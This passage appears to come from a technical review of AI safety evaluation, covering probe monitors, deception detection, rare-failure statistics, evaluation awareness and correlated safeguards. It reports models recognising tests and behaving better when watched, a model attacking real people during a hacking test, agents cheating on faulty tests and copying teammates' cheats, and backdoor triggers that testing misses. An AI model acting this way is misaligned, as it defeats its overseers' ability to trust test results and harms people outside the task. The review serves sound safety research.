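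As with TrajGuard, an attack that the first stage scores too low never reaches the language model. With an averaging probe, the long prompt in the earlier example would score almost exactly the same as a harmless one, so the cascade would accept it without sending it to the language model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which Anthropic has measured on real traffic. It is a cascade for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers while the model writes its answer. In training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that one stray token cannot cause a whole conversation to be flagged. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

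In December 2025 they tested this cascade on live traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Rates on live traffic can differ a lot from those measured beforehand. The researchers had set the threshold of an earlier, single-stage classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it flagged only 0.038% of live traffic.

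The system flagged 0.05% of queries in the live trial, so false alarms cannot exceed that share. The trial provides much less evidence about missed attacks, because finding them would require someone to check the traffic that the system let through. The evidence on misses comes from paid testers, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. This is a strong result, but future attackers may try methods that these testers did not.

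### Probes for lies

Deception is harder to test than misuse because researchers have few natural examples of models lying. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using instructions to be honest or deceptive and role-playing scenarios. It then tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests. The probes did well in several settings, but Apollo cautioned that they were not robust enough to be a defence on their own, as Mahadik and Skapars (2026) note in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*

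In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) applied Apollo's instruction method to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Apollo used. They told the model in some prompts that it was an honest assistant and in others that it was a deceptive one, then inserted the beginning of a true statement as its answer. The inserted words were the same in both cases, and the model had written none of them.

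Several probes separated new examples of this kind perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The best probe reached 0.992 on another dataset where only the instructions differed. On role-playing scenarios, where the honest and deceptive answers also differed, no probe did better than 0.706, while Apollo's probe had reached 0.964. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is a plausible explanation for the gap, but they did not test a larger model.

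They also found that the best way to combine token scores depends on the behaviour. Averaging worked best for recognising high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread across the text. It worked worst for sycophancy, because the sycophantic and candid replies in their data differed mainly in the last word. Averaging can therefore dilute the evidence even in a one-sentence answer.

An AUC also doesn't account for the threshold. If every score on new traffic rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the false-alarm rate increases. With Gaussian scores and a threshold set for one false alarm in 1,000, a rise of one standard deviation increases the rate to about 18 in 1,000.

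### Looking for directions that transfer

A probe may fail on new data because the model doesn't represent the concept there, or because the probe learned something specific to its training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind, and the probes mostly worked on the other kinds too. But their AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the model did have a general truth direction, which training on narrower data had failed to recover.

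Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. For a probe with weights a, and another with weights b trained on the new data, they calculated

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the new activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between a and b. But calculating it requires b, and therefore labelled examples of the new kind of lie. It helps to explain a failure after the fact, but cannot warn a developer about lies that nobody has collected.

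Further training can also change how well a probe transfers. In one comparison, probes for other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model made from it. Like steering vectors, probes therefore need retesting after a model update, even if the traffic stays the same. Directions can even reverse within a conversation, as they did in the experiments with Gemma.

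Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove the misleading parts of the activations before training. They took the 100 directions along which Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied most on role-playing examples, and trained probes on only some of these. When they chose the directions using labelled examples from the new dataset, probes using just 8 to 15 directions did nearly as well as a probe trained on that dataset.

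In practice those labels would be missing, so they also asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it would generalize. The probe then used the 19 directions with the best ratings:

| New dataset | All activations | Directions chosen by a language model | Directions chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

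The method closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset and 25% on the second, which was less similar to the training examples. These results come from one small model and one training dataset.

Mahadik and Skapars looked for better directions without using the training examples. They asked a model to play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and averaged its activations for each character. They then trained probes using only the three directions along which these averages varied most. Across ten datasets about deception and sycophancy, this improved transfer for most pairs of training and test sets. It made some probes worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, so a developer who compared the two methods only on such examples might choose the one that transfers worse. The models were again small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

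### Training on lies that other models told

A probe trained on scripted lies learns from the activations of a model reading someone else's words. These might differ from the same model's activations when it decides to lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that this problem is manageable. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a statement that the model should have known was false. Qwen3.5-397B, the model in the main test, wrote none of the text, and other models wrote nearly all of it.

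The test used AI agents secretly instructed to pursue a second task alongside the user's task. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They subtracted the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes", or the reverse, to cancel out anything in the context that affected both scores. The best probes had an AUC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another. The strongest language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. In the first set of environments, the probes were still improving when the training data ran out.

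So a probe can transfer well from other models' lies to a model's own behaviour, given enough varied examples and a large model. The smallest models did much worse, which fits Bajwa and Poesio's explanation for their weak results.

How well the probe transferred still depended on the role the model was playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. When the prompt said the customer was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials of this goal. The researchers suggest that, in that role, the model may not believe it has the goal. If so, questioning a model before release could miss a goal that appears only in another role.

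The false-alarm rates in the agent tests are also less certain than the AUCs. The researchers compared monitors at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, but set each threshold using the test runs themselves. In the second set of environments, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. Even if the 1% rate held on new traffic, an honest agent would set off at least one alarm in about 40% of 50-step runs, assuming errors were independent across steps.

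## Safety tests as a sample of deployment

Before release, developers also test how often the model itself fails. To apply the results to deployment, they have to assume, as with a probe, that the test cases resemble those the model will receive in use. Suppose a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. If those were i.i.d. draws from the harmful requests that users will send, the result would put an upper limit on how often the model will comply with such requests.

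### The rule of three

If the model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent requests all get a safe answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n independent, randomly sampled tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, where 3 approximates ln(20), or 2.996. For 520 clean results, the bound is 3/520, or about 0.6%. A model that fails on 0.5% of requests would still pass all 520 tests about 7% of the time.

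Rarer harms require proportionally more tests. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, and about 3 million to rule out a rate of one in a million. A model that fails once in a million requests would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean test result should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose the reviewer thinks a failure rate of 1% is as likely as one of 0.5%. After 520 clean results, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it drops only to 44%, and if they are 0.01% and 0.005%, only to 49%. The same benchmark can therefore provide strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. If the higher rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean results could not halve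 its odds.

Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. But if the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both models, its failure is no evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would rarely know the real ones.

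All these calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests, each worded in ten ways that always got the same response, the sample size would be 52 and the upper bound would rise to 5.6%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test normally records only whether each answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, instead measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information about each query, because two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred may both get a refusal when tried once.

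Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel, for which the highest score to expect among n queries grows along a straight line in the logarithm of n:

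highest score ≈ c + k·ln(n)

The method fits c and k to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the fitted line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. At these thresholds −ln p is 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If this pattern continues, −ln p is 3.07 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 4.6%, and 2.05 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 13%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 to include one that gets a harmful answer about one time in eight.

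Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they chose writing one particular harmful sentence as the behaviour, because its probability can be calculated without sampling thousands of answers.

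The alternative was a log-normal method, which in effect fits a bell curve to all the scores and reads off its tail. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. Some very large misses raised these averages, and 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their size. The log-normal method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

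In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. It also worked for a different kind of risk, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received many different system prompts and chose between a safe action and a power-seeking one. Its average error in predicting the highest probability there was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

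The method's explicit assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption by design, because both sets of queries came from one pool. They therefore tested extrapolation to more queries, but not to queries from a different distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but note that attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses.

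### Repeating the same question

A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), focuses on how much the answers to a single query vary. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

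Mistakes by the model that judged the answers can greatly change these counts. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never complied. The counts still show why one answer per request is a weak test. Sampling more answers can also change how models rank. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied on the single-answer test, but after 10,000 tries Qwen had given a harmful answer to 64% of requests, fewer than Llama.

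Sampling every request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They add a steering vector that makes the model more likely to comply, sample answers from the steered model, and correct for the steering. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) is the steered model's, then

estimated risk = average of [p(x)/q(x) if x is harmful, and 0 otherwise]

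Suppose the original model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000 and the steered model one time in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time, while 500 from the steered model would contain about 50. If each of those 50 is 1,000 times less probable under the original model, each counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. In the paper's tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

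This use of steering avoids most of the problems described earlier. The vector doesn't have to represent harmfulness or work equally well on every request, because the weights correct for how it changes the probabilities. But if the steered model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model does produce, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

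Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in deployment. They instead estimate the risk for many requests and use extreme value theory to extrapolate to unseen ones, which again assumes that the unseen requests resemble the tested ones.

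### Triggers that tests rarely contain

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly tests can mislead when that premise fails. The setting has two models. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except when its input contains a trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs, and L is the extra loss it causes when it appears. A tester runs m tests, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average loss in deployment. However clever the estimate, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

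(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If the trigger rate is 10⁻⁵ in tests and 1% in use, there are 1,000 tests, and the loss gap is 1, this comes to 0.0025 × 0.99, or about 0.0025.

The proof uses the 99% chance that none of the 1,000 tests contains the trigger. In that case the tester sees the same evidence from either model and must give the same estimate. But the true risks are 0 and 0.01, so any estimate is off by at least 0.005 for one of them. Srivastava's general argument is loose by a factor of two at this step, so the true worst-case error is closer to 0.005 than to 0.0025.

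The unsafe model would fail 10,000 times in a million uses, a real failure rate of 1%, even though the error is only 0.0025. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but for this model it would be wrong 99% of the time.

More tests help only when there are enough of them to hit the trigger. The bound is still 0.0009 after 100,000 tests but falls to 0.0001 after 300,000, when the tester has a 95% chance of having seen the trigger at least once. The 300,000 figure comes from applying the rule of three to the trigger instead of the failure.

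This can happen even when the model is not deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers tested on very few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows. Another is a chatbot whose users write much ruder prompts than the ones it was tested on.

This worst-case result applies to a passive tester, who draws inputs from a fixed source and cannot see deployment. Most safety testers actively search for failures. Srivastava has a separate bound for them, but it is only about 0.0000025 in the example above. The proof chooses triggers at random from all possible inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in testing. To make triggers rare for active testers but common in use, Srivastava needs a cryptographic construction in which someone in the deployment environment has a secret key for producing them and the testers don't. That could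 describe a planted backdoor, but it fits the snow example poorly, because a tester who knew where the car would be sold could test it there.

Looking inside the model can also help. Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester with an imperfect probe would need, but the calculation requires samples from deployment and the probe's error rates on them, which are hard to get before release.

### Models that recognise tests

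The most worrying trigger is the absence of signs that the model is in a test. A model that behaves well only when it sees such signs would misbehave rarely in testing and often in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, is now common. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI presents this research in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figure. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

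The trend is recent and extends beyond American companies. An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) cites a research lab's report that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

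A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tries to measure when models do act on it, using tools that read their internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that these readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the safety results, or even in which direction.

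A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a related Anthropic model, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A developer who had run only the labelled prompt would have underestimated the cheating rate almost fivefold. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because it covers a single task and took only a few days.

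A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave worse, because it believes nothing is at stake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was at stake. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model.

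A test is distorted when an AI model's suspicion that it is being tested differs between testing and real use. Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. A simulated user or file system may look fake, while a request to retrain an AI model's values may look like a test wherever it appears. If the same request would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test is representative in this respect.

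To measure the first source, Souly and colleagues reran tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code in a simulated environment. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But even in the improved environment, the models could recognise the scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research as tests. None of the four models in the study sabotaged any research. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might do so only when it is confident of escaping detection, or only in response to some other trigger.

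### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the test distribution resemble deployment by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast for deployment. After release, the researchers apply the same check to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

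The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, covering August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business customers, developers using the API, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. As a comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). With other misbehaviour included, such as deceiving users about tools, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Three of the changes between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were:

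| Content | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Simulated rate per 100,000 | Challenging Prompts failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |

In the extremism row, both models passed every challenging prompt, so the test missed an increase of about 18-fold in the real rate. Because the researchers counted a tie as wrong, this category accounts for three of the Challenging Prompts' six wrong answers. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the two methods disagreed on five of them, and the simulation was right each time.

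Forecasting the rate itself was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts before seeing the results, although they improved the simulation after the model's release. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

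One reason is that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is some support for the method, since developers most need to know about large changes, though nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

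The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, showed that the simulation would still have revealed the problem before release.

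To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. They isolated the effect of the older conversations by comparing the two simulated rates, and the effect of the simulated environment by comparing GPT-5.4's real rate with the simulated rate on its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from the environment. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

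So the prompts were a fairly good sample of deployment, but the conditions in which the model answered them were not. The i.i.d. assumption applies to everything that affects the model's behaviour, including its tools and what they return. It is especially hard to satisfy with agents, which may read and change files hundreds of times in one task. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools. When it had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, another model mistook the simulated sessions for the real ones 49.5% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

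Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 99–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 34% of the time otherwise, like Fable 5.2 with and without the extra line. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test, it will cheat in 7.3% of tests and 32.7% of real tasks. If it thought it was in a test equally often in both settings, the two cheating rates would match, however often that was.

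Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category.

The method cannot forecast how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked, because old conversations contain no such uses. It can also miss rare behaviours. The GPT-5.4 check of real traffic covered about 700,000 replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If there are at most ten undiscovered kinds, and the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new kinds with rates above about 0.003%. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur about 29,000 times in a billion replies. A simulation of 1 million conversations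 has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

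## Safeguards that are assumed to fail independently

Tests cannot rule out rare failures, and each of the safeguards described so far misses some cases. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this *defence in depth*. A nuclear plant, for example, uses reliable equipment and also has monitoring and emergency plans in case the equipment fails.

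*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind appeals to the idea in its strategy against misuse, that OpenAI lists it as a core principle, and that the researcher Neel Nanda recommends interpretability as one layer among several. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

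### Multiplying the miss rates

If n safeguards miss a harmful action with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them miss it is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in ten billion. If the ten always fail at the same time instead, they all fail together one time in ten.

Multiplying the failure rates also requires that every safeguard check every case and that any one of them can stop the action. It does not apply to a cascade in which a language model reads only what a probe flags, because an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. Adding safeguards also increases false alarms. Ten independent safeguards that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block almost 10%.

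### Common-cause failures

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. A *common-cause failure* is one in which a single cause disables several components, as when dirt blocks the pipe fitting that two pressure sensors share. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the most widely used model, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures has a cause common to all the components and that the rest are independent. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p, this gives roughly

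joint failure rate = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.1:

| Safeguards | Independent | A tenth of failures shared (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

If a tenth of failures are shared, ten safeguards together are no better than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time, and the last seven barely reduce the joint failure rate. Reducing β, the shared fraction, to 1% would cut the joint failure rate to 0.1%.

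The model is pessimistic in one respect, since a real common cause might disable only some of the safeguards. But the example's value of β is not extreme. An industrial standard gives values of 1–10% for sensors, depending on what the sensors share, such as their design, software, maintenance staff or location. AI safeguards can share a base model, training data and developers. Evaluation awareness could be another common cause of failure, because an AI that recognises tests might behave well in all of them.

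Safeguards can also fail together without a shared fault, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each safeguard misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 55% of difficult ones, and one attack in ten is difficult. Each safeguard then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if their failures are independent among attacks of the same difficulty, about one attack in 4,000 gets past all ten safeguards, and nearly all of those attacks are difficult.

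### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making a model behave as people intend:

- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards answers that people prefer.
- RLAIF uses an AI's judgements in place of people's.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge.
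- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result.
- Representation engineering includes steering and other changes to activations.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

The table shows which techniques they thought might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
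|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
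| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behaviour generalizes dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

They left three entries open: debate on cost, and Scientist AI on abilities and collusion.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven weaknesses and take the fewest resources to use with current models. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two techniques.

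These entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. They count a condition as a weakness of a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance that the technique fails, so two techniques with the same weakness might still fail at different times. Their text is also inconsistent with their summary table in places. For example, they write that AIs working on parts of an amplified task may deceive or collude, but the table lists neither as a weakness of iterated amplification. They also leave out known problems, such as the unreliability of steering vectors.

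### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many safeguards are language models that review the work of other models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar models write, defend and test a piece of software, every stage is likely to miss some of the same defects.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. Some of the excess may come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But the more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors, even after adjusting for features such as developer and size. A model used to judge other models' answers accepts a wrong answer if it would have given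 the same one, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that excludes agreement expected from accuracy alone. Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

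For layered safeguards, the more important question is how often models are wrong at the same time. If two judges each err with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of φ, both err with probability

p² + φp(1 − p)

If two judges each err 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the chance that both err from 1% to 5.5%. The same correlation raises that chance by a larger factor when the judges are more accurate. If each errs 0.1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 raises it from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

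Measured correlations are often higher than that. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using different companies' models hardly helped, since across all six frontier judges in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies as among three of Google's Gemini models.

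For a panel of n judges, statisticians convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)φ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on how pairs of sentences relate. The judges' average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. Still, differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would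 achieve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If any one safeguard can stop an action, a harmful action is blocked even when only one safeguard detects it, whereas a majority vote would let it through. However, this arrangement also raises more false alarms than a majority vote.

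### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the examples so far, the models err separately but in similar ways. Engineers distinguish this from a *cascading failure*, in which one component's failure causes others to fail. AI agents can fail this way when they read each other's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents to report impossible tasks and forbade tricks to pass the tests. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code in a shared record and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

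If three agents each cheat 4% of the time, independently of one another, all three cheat about once in 16,000 attempts. But if the first cheats 4% of the time and each of the others copies it 94% of the time, all three cheat about once in 28 attempts.

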